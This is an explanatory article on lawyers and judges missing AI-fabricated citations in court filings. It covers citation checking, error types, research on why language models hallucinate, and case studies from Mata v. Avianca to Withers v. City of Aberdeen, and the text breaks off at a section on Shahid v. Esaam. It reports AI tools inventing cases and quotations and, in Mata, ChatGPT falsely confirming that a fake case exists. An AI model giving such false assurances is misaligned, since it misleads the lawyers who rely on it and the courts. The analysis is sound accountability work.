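# Lawyers and judges who miss fabricated citations in AI-drafted court filings

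## How legal citations work and how AI tools get them wrong

Lawyers support their legal arguments to a court by citing authorities, meaning earlier court decisions, statutes and rules. Since AI chatbots came into general use, lawyers and people who represent themselves have filed papers citing decisions that an AI tool made up. In 2023, a federal court in New York published the first opinion penalising lawyers for this, *Mata v. Avianca*. A fabricated citation either leads to no real case or combines one case's name with another's reference.

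The Wyoming Chancery Court (2025) addressed a fabricated citation in July of that year. A person appearing without a lawyer had cited "Finch v. Smith, CH-2023-0000021 (Wyo. Chan. Ct. 2023)", supposedly a decision of that same court. The case number has the same format as the litigant's own, CH-2025-0000002, but no such case exists. The judge said the court could not be sure, without doing its own research, whether the other legal rules in the filing were also fictitious.

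That doubt matters because courts in countries such as the United States, England and Canada decide disputes partly by following what earlier courts decided in similar ones. A ruling from a higher court in the same system binds them, and a ruling from elsewhere may persuade them. A lawyer's statement of a legal rule therefore carries little weight without an earlier case to support it. The citation lets the opponent and the judge find that case and check whether it supports the statement. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) therefore treats a fabricated citation as equivalent to made-up law.

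### The parts of a citation

A full citation to a real American case looks like this: *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007).

| Part | In this citation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Blackwell v. Eskin | The parties |
| Volume | 916 | The volume of the reporter, a published series of court decisions |
| Reporter | A.2d | Atlantic Reporter, second series, which covers Pennsylvania and other eastern states |
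| First page | 1123 | Where the decision begins |
| Pincite | 1128–29 | The exact pages the lawyer relies on |
| Court | Pa. Super. Ct. | Pennsylvania Superior Court, an appeals court |
| Year | 2007 | The year of the decision |

Lawyers call the process of verifying a citation cite-checking. To confirm that the case exists, someone with a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, types in "916 A.2d 1123", opens the decision and compares its name, court and year with the citation. The checker then goes to page 1128, compares any quoted words with the original, and judges whether the passage supports the sentence in the brief, which can mean reading much more of the opinion. The last step is to check whether a later court has overruled the decision. Westlaw's KeyCite service does this automatically when a lawyer opens a case, according to the appellate lawyer Ehrlich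 (2026) in *How AI introduces errors into your documents*.

Checking a citation is harder without a subscription. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, has gaps in its coverage, often lacks the reporter's page numbers and does not show whether a case is still good law. Liu and colleagues assembled briefs for a test, and CourtListener returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in them, so an empty result does not prove that a case is invented. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal described the check as "a simple search on CanLII".

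### Who could catch a false citation

In an American case, a drafter, a signing lawyer, co-counsel, opposing counsel, a law clerk and a judge may all handle the same citation. The drafter is often a junior lawyer, but whoever signs the filing has the heaviest duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (govinfo, 2022), the signer certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal claims rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The same standard applies to people without lawyers, though courts may take their situation into account.

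The standard is objective. In 1993 the rule's advisory committee wrote that it wanted no "empty-head pure-heart" justification for patently frivolous arguments, so sincere belief in an invented case is not enough. The committee had been more lenient about time and teamwork. Its 1983 notes say that a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had and whether the signer relied on another lawyer. Neither factor is much of an excuse for skipping a lookup that takes a minute, but the rule gives judges real discretion when a signer didn't read thirty opinions on the eve of a deadline.

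A lawyer from out of state usually needs local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to the court, who may sign papers that someone else wrote. The 1993 notes call the signer's responsibility "nondelegable", and a Wyoming federal judge, Kelly Rankin, applied that word strictly in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*. LawSites' *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) reported that Rankin fined one lawyer $3,000 and the supervising lawyer and local counsel $1,000 each. The local counsel had taken no part in preparing the motion. Mondaq's *Signature Sanctions* quotes Rankin as saying that "blind reliance on another attorney can be an improper delegation of this duty".

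Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour under state rules of professional conduct. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, which has the usual wording, prohibits a lawyer from "knowingly" making a false statement of law to a court or failing to correct one. So a lawyer who files an invented case in good faith probably does not break this rule when filing it, but does break it by learning the truth and not correcting the statement.

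The American Bar Association (ABA), the country's largest lawyers' organisation, derives a more practical duty from such rules in Formal Opinion 512. According to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, lawyers must review AI output, including citations, and correct it before filing, and partners must set AI policies and supervise their staff. The ABA accepts that experience with a particular tool can justify lighter review. A writer in the National Law Review calls that the wrong guidance, because developers change their models so often that last week's experience may not predict today's reliability.

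Rule 11 makes opposing counsel responsible only for their own papers, but they have a motive to check the other side's citations because exposing a fabrication helps their client. They can serve a motion for sanctions, then file it if the other side does not withdraw or correct the paper within 21 days. The law clerk, a lawyer on the judge's staff who researches the law and often drafts rulings, checks citations for the judge. The 1983 committee called detecting violations part of the court's responsibility but did not specify what a court must look up. Liu and colleagues cite a series of decisions in which courts agree that opponents, clerks and judges are badly placed to do the checking that a filer skipped.

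A January 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) describes nearly the whole chain of events. A new lawyer in a New York office used AI while helping to prepare a memorandum. The senior lawyer there did not read the cited cases and asked local co-counsel to sign and file it. Lawyers in the judge's chambers caught the hallucinations, or false content that an AI model presents as fact.

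### Five types of error, by the work of finding them

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five types. A single citation can contain more than one.

A **non-existent case** is the easiest error to find. In a Nevada lawsuit, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and a search for it finds nothing. A first lookup also reveals a **name mismatch**, if the checker reads the case name at the top of the page. One ChatGPT-written document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The reference is real, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so someone who only checks that the reference leads to a case will miss the error.

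A **wrong pincite** takes longer to catch, because the checker has to open the cited page and look for the point. In an example that Liu and colleagues constructed, "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511". Such an error is weak evidence of AI use, since the same researchers' software found more than ten citation typos by human authors in briefs filed before 2022.

To catch a **misquotation**, the checker must compare the quotation with the decision word for word. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* as giving courts "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words are not in the decision, but they are easy to believe because *Chambers* does concern the inherent power of courts to punish misconduct. Ehrlich nearly filed a brief with this kind of error. It cited one case three times. The first two uses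 were accurate, so Ehrlich had mentally marked the case as verified by the third, which contained an invented quotation.

A **misrepresented authority**, a real case cited for something it does not say, takes the most work to detect. For example, a defence lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, listed in the table above, with a pincite, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content of a statement and where it came from. Every part of the citation is real, but Liu and colleagues found that the decision contains nothing on the point. To establish that, someone has to read and understand the opinion.

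Ehrlich ranks the errors by a different measure, how hard they are to detect, and puts the invented quotation last as the hardest. A good false quotation is hard to notice because it matches the real opinion in substance and style, but a checker who compares the texts quickly gets a definite answer. Checking a misrepresented authority requires legal judgement, and two competent lawyers may disagree about what a case stands for.

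Ehrlich also explains why ordinary cite-checking did not always include comparing quotations word for word with the decision. When lawyers copied a passage from a decision themselves, the copying served as that check, but nobody has done this copying for an AI draft.

### Why a language model writes a plausible citation

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that larger models stop making mistakes in spelling and matching brackets because these follow consistent patterns. But no pattern predicts a pet's birthday, so a model can't work out the date if it wasn't in the training text.

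A legal citation combines predictable patterns with arbitrary facts. The reporter depends on the court, and the volume number rises with the year, so a model can learn to produce a believable combination. But it can't work out page 1123 from the names Blackwell and Eskin. A model that has learned the patterns without the particular fact will tend to produce a citation that looks right but has the wrong details, much like the Wyoming docket number.

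Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this into mathematics. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of sorting answers into valid and invalid. To sort with the model's own probabilities, count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. Then test this sorter on a mixture, half true statements and half random errors. The result is a lower limit:

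error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of wrong ones, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the threshold and their share of the training text. The factor of two appears because each kind of mistake has half weight in the mixture. The model will often write false statements to which it gives a high probability. When it gives true statements too little probability, most of the remainder goes to false ones. For page numbers, |V|/|E| is tiny because there are far more wrong pages than right ones. Standard training also keeps δ small, so a model that cannot distinguish right page numbers from wrong ones will write wrong ones.

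For facts with no pattern behind them, the same researchers derive a rule of thumb that the error rate after this first training stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A famous Supreme Court decision appears in thousands of documents, while a routine state ruling may appear in very few. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier form of the result, and its first example of false output is references to nonexistent articles.

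These limits apply to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, and the rule of thumb assumes that facts are entirely random, which citations are not. The limits also don't make fabrication inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". Later training is meant to encourage that answer, and Kalai and colleagues say it has had limited success because of how developers grade their models. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. One declined to answer 52% of them and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The other declined 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The second model scores higher on accuracy even though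 it gave almost three times as many false answers.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. A court filing is much more like a test with this penalty than like the usual test, because a blank leaves the lawyer with some extra research, while a false citation can lead to a fine.

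Kalai and colleagues support their account of training with a proof, but their account of grading rests on an argument from incentives. They did not retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it fabricated less. Evidence from law is consistent with their view but does not settle the question. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the correct holding and included "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were low-cost models running with little or no reasoning, and choosing from a list differs from drafting a brief, so the figures show a tendency rather than a rate to expect in practice.

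### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Commercial legal research tools try to avoid the problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database for documents that match the user's question and puts passages from them in the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages and cites them. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, says in *A legal professional's guide to building AI skills* that grounding answers in retrieved documents is what separates professional legal AI from general-purpose chatbots.

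Drawing citations from a database does help prevent fabrication. The case name, volume and page come from the database record, so the model need not reconstruct them from its training, and a product can keep invented cases out by blocking any citation without a matching record. Ehrlich accepts this but points out that it addresses only the error that is easiest to catch. The model still composes its description of the case word by word, so it can put quotation marks around a paraphrase or cite a real decision for a proposition the court never adopted. If the database has nothing on the point, the search may return a case on a related subject, and Kalai and colleagues note that all-or-nothing grading still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds nothing.

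RAG therefore mainly removes the errors that a one-minute lookup would expose and leaves those that can be found only by reading the case. A lawyer who clicks on each citation in a draft written with RAG and sees a real case open has confirmed very little about what the draft says. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

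## Court cases that show how lawyers missed fabricated citations

A judge who suspects that a filing cites an invented case often issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction (a penalty for misconduct). Many lawyers answer under oath, and some attach emails, drafts or chatbot logs. A reader can use these documents to trace a false citation from one person to the next and see what each of them did with it.

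### Mata v. Avianca: twelve weeks of missed lookups

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel, a federal judge in New York, questioned two lawyers under oath on 8 June 2023 and published findings two weeks later. Their client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. The airline, Avianca, asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for their argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit.

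Steven Schwartz did the research, but he was not admitted to practise in this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. Schwartz had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts by his own account. Their firm had no Westlaw or Lexis subscription, and its account with another service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took to be "like a super search engine". He first asked it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). When he then asked for supporting case law, and later typed "show me more cases", ChatGPT made up cases.

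Schwartz had only ChatGPT's excerpts of these decisions, never a full text. He confirmed two of the cases on Fastcase, but found nothing when he searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one. If he searched before the first, he cited the case despite having failed to find it. He told Castel that he "just never thought it could be made up" and had supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to get. The citation itself should have ruled that out, since F.3d stands for the Federal Reporter, a published series.

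LoDuca, who had the next chance to catch the fabricated citations, signed the filing under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. He had read it for "a flow" and for "large grammatical errors". He did not open any of the cases, though looking up a single citation on a free case-law website would have stopped the filing. He had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and trusted his work, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

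Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, and their reply of 15 March named seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but still assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere. If either man had looked them up that day, the damage would have been limited to one bad filing. Castel wrote that if LoDuca and Schwartz had admitted what they had done at about this time, the record "would look quite different".

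The court then searched for the cases itself, could not find several of them, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. Schwartz attached excerpts that ChatGPT had written, although the order should have forced a check of the citations, because nobody can copy a decision without opening it. The covering affidavit said that the excerpts were what an unnamed "online database" made available and that one of the nine decisions could not be found. Schwartz testified that he walked the affidavit to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away, and that LoDuca looked it over and signed it.

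By then LoDuca did not need a database to spot the fabrication. The *Varghese* excerpt starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz said the cases had convinced him because they had captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts. Those features would satisfy someone who skims, but either lawyer would have spotted the fabrication by reading the text carefully.

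On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to show cause. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT, instead of checking a database, whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. On 25 May, when he first admitted that the cases were false, he presented the answer as an assurance that had misled him. On 6 June he said that he had asked only after the May order, when he already suspected the truth, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion.

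Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because of their misleading statements to the court. LoDuca had obtained extra time by writing that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. Schwartz had written that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that ChatGPT was his research. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to the six judges named as having written the fake opinions.

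The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm listed three of the fabricated cases among the authorities in the first version of their own brief on sanctions, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

### Two firms that relied on each other

Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, could not claim in April 2025, as Schwartz could in early 2023, that he had not known a chatbot could invent cases. Copeland had read the California bar's guidance on AI and knew that he had to double-check AI's sources. He and lawyers from a second firm, K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. The C.D. Cal. (2025) file, from the federal court for the Central District of California, contains sworn statements by Copeland and two K&L Gates lawyers, along with the sanctions order by Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special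 master to settle disputes over documents.

On 7 April, Wilner asked for a short extra brief. It was due on 14 April, the day Copeland had a trial starting, so on 9 April he emailed his colleagues an outline to work from. He had prepared the outline with three AI products (CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google Gemini), but his email did not mention them.

Keian Vahedy, the K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief, researched further cases on Westlaw and verified each one. He did not verify the cases in Copeland's outline because he had once worked at Ellis George, trusted its standards, and believed the cases were "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave high-level comments on the draft and "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland's firm took charge of finalising and filing the brief, and Copeland swore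 that he too had assumed the check was complete.

Vahedy checked what he had found himself but accepted what a senior colleague had sent. He was working on the same brief with the same subscription in both cases, so lack of skill or access cannot explain the difference. K&L Gates's cautious AI policy did not help either. The firm blocked its lawyers from tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training, but the AI research arrived by email from another firm.

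About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. One of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, came with the quotation "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." The lawyers said in their statements that this was a correct proposition of law, and Wilner agreed that the hallucinations "weren't too far off the mark" on the substance. He did not think this excused them, but it may help explain why several experienced lawyers read the brief without questioning the quotation. It matched what they expected the law to be, so only a search for the case could have exposed the fabrication.

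Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April. The authorities interested him, so he looked some of them up. At around 4 pm he emailed the lawyers that he could not find *Booth* or a quotation attributed to another case, *National Steel Products*. About two hours later, the lawyers filed a new version that replaced those two items but still contained roughly half a dozen other AI errors. Vahedy's covering email said that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Keech later said he had been confident that Wilner had caught all the errors, which he had attributed to trouble formatting and uploading the file.

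Wilner described the resubmission as perhaps the worst of the failures. The lawyers had treated a warning about the reliability of the whole brief as a list of two corrections. They checked every citation only after he ordered them to do so under oath, and even then they seem to have made a mistake. All three sworn lists give page 477 as the correct pincite for a passage in *National Steel Products* that Wilner had already reported finding on page 483.

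Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle" and penalised no individual. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 went towards State Farm's. He also struck the briefs and refused Lacey's request for documents, so the mistake harmed the client as well. Copeland could not tell which of the three tools had produced the errors, or whether he had copied something down wrongly, so the case is not good evidence against any one product.

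### Research from a client and from a barrister

In England, solicitors usually prepare a case and instruct a barrister to argue it, so a citation can easily reach a court through someone who did not research it. Sharp (2025) dealt with two such cases together in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*.

In one of them, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, filed witness statements containing legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources. Hussain verified none of it. A judicial assistant later listed 45 citations that the two men had put before the court and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others lacked the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the application. The Law Gazette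 reported 49 false authorities from the hearing. The assistant's list is the safer source because it covers each citation individually and separates invented cases from real ones that Al-Haroun had misused.

Sharp found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research. According to the Law Gazette, Hussain's barrister told the court that a client's eagerness to supply research should be a "red flag" for any competent solicitor. Another barrister had seen the papers earlier and advised against making the application, but apparently did not point out that any of the cases were fake. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application and noticed. Sharp took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the decision was fake, because a deliberate attempt to mislead that judge "was always going to fail".

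In the other case, a homeless man, Frederick Ayinde, wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed his application. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted his claim and cited five cases that do not exist. The reference she gave for one, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed Forey, did not normally check barristers' citations. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, said it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist.

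That explains the first filing, but not what happened over the next month. On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases, and on 18 February he wrote that they did not exist. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times and never received them. It could have settled the question without her by searching the National Archives' free website. Instead, Forey drafted a reply that described the problem as "cosmetic errors", and Amadigwe approved it on condition that "me" and "I" became "we". Like LoDuca, he had edited a document's wording and left its legal content to someone else.

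*Ayinde* is weak evidence about AI itself, although it appears in many discussions of AI in court. Forey denied using AI tools for research, then said she might have unknowingly relied on AI-written summaries from ordinary web searches. The court received no coherent explanation, and it did not decide whether she had cited fake cases deliberately or had used AI and lied about it. Either way, the solicitor failed to check the citations. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and Sharp's court referred Forey, Amadigwe and Hussain to their professional regulators.

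Sharp's judgment also contains a small error. An appendix of earlier cases from England and abroad says that Castel, the judge in *Mata*, imposed $5,000 on each of two lawyers and on their firm, when he had imposed a single $5,000 penalty. People misdescribed cases long before chatbots did, so a wrong description in a legal document doesn't prove that AI wrote it.

### Real cases with invented contents

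The brief in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) cited only real authorities. A court had appointed a lawyer, Steven Howe, at public expense to represent John Farris, who was appealing an increase in his sentence for having a leadership role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to it.

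The judges' first clue was the name of the file he submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them. One was supposedly from the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the other two were from the court's own decisions. The brief also misrepresented both decisions:

| Decision | What Howe's brief claimed | What the court had decided |
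|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed a similar increase | The court upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court struck out an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone | The court struck out the increase over a question of counting, and the defendant had admitted supervising |

Retrieval does not prevent these errors. Just clicking through to the decisions would not have exposed them, but reading *Washington* to the end would have shown that the court ruled the opposite way.

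Time pressure is a poor explanation, because six hours of editing allows enough time to read two decisions. Howe said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it in this way for an appeal. His reply brief, which he put through the same process, repeated two of the false quotations. He had no disciplinary record in forty years of practice.

Howe admitted that AI had produced the three quotations, so the evidence that the tool was at fault is stronger than in *Lacey*. However, the opinion does not reproduce CoCounsel's draft, so readers cannot compare it with what Howe filed or see whether it included a warning. The Sixth Circuit held that citing real cases "does not absolve him". The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from it and sent their opinion to the officials who handle lawyer discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

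### Local counsel who left the briefs to someone else

Like Howe, the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* filed several papers with the same faults, but here an opponent warned them partway through. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in Oregon's federal court in a dispute over a winery. Stephen Brigandi of California was her lead lawyer, and Timothy Murphy was her local counsel in Oregon. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), which a legal data company published, follows the two sanctions orders page by page.

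The plaintiffs' first brief, in January 2025, cited two cases that do not exist. Their second, on 4 April, cited seven more. That same day, the defendants identified the two in the January brief and suggested that AI may have hallucinated them. On 2 May the plaintiffs filed a third brief with six more invented cases. In total, the briefs cited 15 non-existent cases and included eight false quotations attributed to real sources. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), in the Washington State legal publication NWSidebar, gives the same count.

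At the end of May, after the defendants had asked for sanctions, the plaintiffs filed amended briefs. These left out the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited for, now with no authority. In one place the only change was to remove the quotation marks. Judge Mark Clarke wrote, "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup." He dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently.

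It is not certain who used the AI. Clarke cited unrebutted evidence that Couvrette herself had probably drafted the briefs with it. Brigandi said in a later filing that he never used AI. Both statements could be true, in which case Brigandi, much like Hussain in England, filed a client's research under a lawyer's name.

Published totals for the sanctions differ slightly, at about $109,700 or about $110,200, and the orders support the higher figure. Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, at $500 for each of the 15 cases and $1,000 for each of the eight quotations. He then awarded the defendants $94,704.38 in costs and legal fees, for a total of $110,204.38. *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026) confirms both amounts. The lower total probably comes from rounding the fine down to $15,000.

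Murphy's share was 15% of the fees, or $14,205.66. He had not signed the briefs, and in January 2025 he had written that Brigandi would handle every aspect of the motion. He glanced through the first brief three days after Brigandi filed it, did not review the later ones, and learned of the fake cases from the other side's lawyer in May. Besides paying his share, he must attach the ruling to any future request to sponsor an out-of-state lawyer in that court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported.

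Clarke sanctioned Murphy for wilfully failing to "meaningfully participate" in the case, as the Oregon court's rules require local counsel to do. But according to Vaquill, Clarke also wrote that this duty does not ordinarily oblige local counsel to check the lead lawyer's citations. The Wyoming judge in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, by contrast, had fined local counsel for signing a motion without checking it. A Delaware court did not sanction local counsel who had received the brief at the last minute.

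The three outcomes can be reconciled by looking at whether each lawyer signed and how much time he or she had. The Wyoming lawyer had signed. Murphy had not, but he chose not to take part even though he had months to do so. The Delaware lawyer had almost no time to read anything. These distinctions are sensible as a matter of fairness, but they offer little protection against false citations, because in Oregon a diligent local lawyer need not look up a single case, and in Delaware late delivery can excuse a lawyer who had no time to. When a brief lists two lawyers, it may therefore be that only one had any duty to check it, and in *Couvrette* that lawyer failed to do so.

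### A check that someone carried out

None of the lawyers described so far claimed to have checked every citation before filing. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright lawsuit by music publishers against the company that makes the chatbot Claude, Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins said they had carried out a manual citation check. They explained in May 2025 that they had asked Claude to format a reference to an academic article in an expert witness's statement. The article was real and the link led to it, but Claude gave the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers missed the mistake in their manual check.

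This was an academic source rather than a legal authority, but the error is the same as a name mismatch in a case citation. A working link probably made it harder to notice. The episode also shows that using an AI tool for a clerical task can introduce errors into the citation of a source that a person found and chose. Lawyers who check only AI research would not think to check such a citation.

Latham & Watkins is one of the largest law firms in the world, so a shortage of staff or databases was not the obstacle. The ABA Journal's *Apparent AI errors snag BigLaw firm* describes a case involving another large firm in Oregon in October 2025. The federal judge Michael Simon threatened sanctions against the Green Building Initiative, the plaintiff in a trademark case, and its lawyers. He called one case they had cited "totally fake" and another "almost real". An almost real citation is the kind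 most likely to get past a quick look. The problem also occurs outside private practice. In *Fivehouse* (2026), a federal prosecutor wrote the faulty filing.

### How far to trust the court record

Court papers are unusually good evidence of how a particular error went unnoticed, because few other professions produce sworn, dated statements from everyone who handled a mistake. In *Lacey*, three lawyers gave separate accounts of the same week that largely agreed. Their statements also included admissions against their own interest, such as Vahedy's that he had checked only his own cases.

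Documents deserve more trust than recollections. Schwartz's chatbot log shows what he asked for. His testimony is less reliable because he was trying to avoid a sanction, and Castel rejected parts of it. For instance, Schwartz claimed he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department", but Castel did not believe that a litigator with three decades' experience would think so. In *Ayinde*, the judge who first heard the case recorded Forey as saying that she kept copies of her cases in a box. He pointed out that nobody can photocopy a case that does not exist, and Forey later denied saying she kept copies. Lawyers who blame an error on misplaced trust in a colleague may be telling the truth, but that explanation also makes them look better than admitting they didn't bother to check.

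These cases cannot show how often lawyers miss fabricated citations, because they include only errors that someone found and a judge chose to write about. The most serious errors also attract the most attention. The ABA Journal quotes Clarke calling *Couvrette* "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". Courts do not hear about the invented cases that lawyers catch before filing, so the failures cannot be compared with successful checks. The record also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. These are likely to be mostly misquotations and misrepresented authorities, because a search for the case does not reveal them. In *Farris*, the judges first became suspicious because of a file name that Howe could have changed in a few seconds.

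## When opposing lawyers and judges missed them too

When a lawyer signs a filing that contains a false citation, the opposing lawyers or the judge may still catch it. Opponents found the false cases in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Couvrette*, and judges found the errors in *Lacey* and *Farris*. In other cases neither the opponents nor the judge noticed in time, and some false citations ended up in the courts' own orders.

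Opponents who do this checking can wait a long time to be paid for it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who lost a case over AI-generated citations. In October 2026 the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the citations, because he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves.

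### Withers v. City of Aberdeen: invented cases on both sides

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, in a contract dispute over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi signed a *Sanctions Order* in the case on 8 June 2026. The order lists six citations to cases that do not exist, four in the city's briefs and two in a brief for Withers.

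On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the papers, which also carried a local lawyer's signature. Kathryn Williams, for the city, got the cases she cited from an AI research tool. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, used a program called First Drafts to write her brief. Neither checked the results. Wilson's brief opposed a city motion whose supporting memorandum cited an invented case, *Miller v. City of Greenville*, 243 So. 2d 81. She could have exposed it by looking it up.

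Aycock's order mentions no complaint from either side about the other's citations. The court raised the matter itself after it could not find the cases, and all four lawyers said they learned of the false citations in their own filings from the court. A lawyer who does not look up the cases in her own brief is unlikely to look up those in her opponent's, so a side that uses AI carelessly is probably also less likely to catch the other side's false citations.

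Invented cases reached the court here even though Williams had a motive to check them. Three of the city's were in a brief disputing legal fees that the court had ordered the city's lawyers, not the city, to pay, so her own money was at stake. Her firm's policy also required lawyers to verify the tool's output. She first told Aycock that the tool's makers had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, then said that it was supposed to cover the region.

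The local lawyers added little protection. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of Wilson's drafts with her but did not review the citations. Mark McClinton had previously let Williams put his signature on papers he had not read. He did not know she was filing these two and did not read them when the court's automatic notice arrived.

After the court's warning, Ridgeway checked every citation in the filings Withers had made since the case moved to Mississippi. She found misrepresentations of law, a false quotation, and a second use of one of the invented cases. The court had searched the briefs on two motions, and the only errors it found were nonexistent cases. As in *Lacey*, the harder-to-find errors emerged only when someone checked everything.

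Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500 and barred both from the court for two years. She removed the local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each. Aycock did not believe Wilson's statement that she did not know AI could invent cases. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two more papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

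### Shahid v. Esaam: a false citation becomes a court order

In many American trial courts, the winning side drafts the order and the judge edits or signs it. This saves the judge time, but a citation from the lawyer's draft can end up in the court's order.

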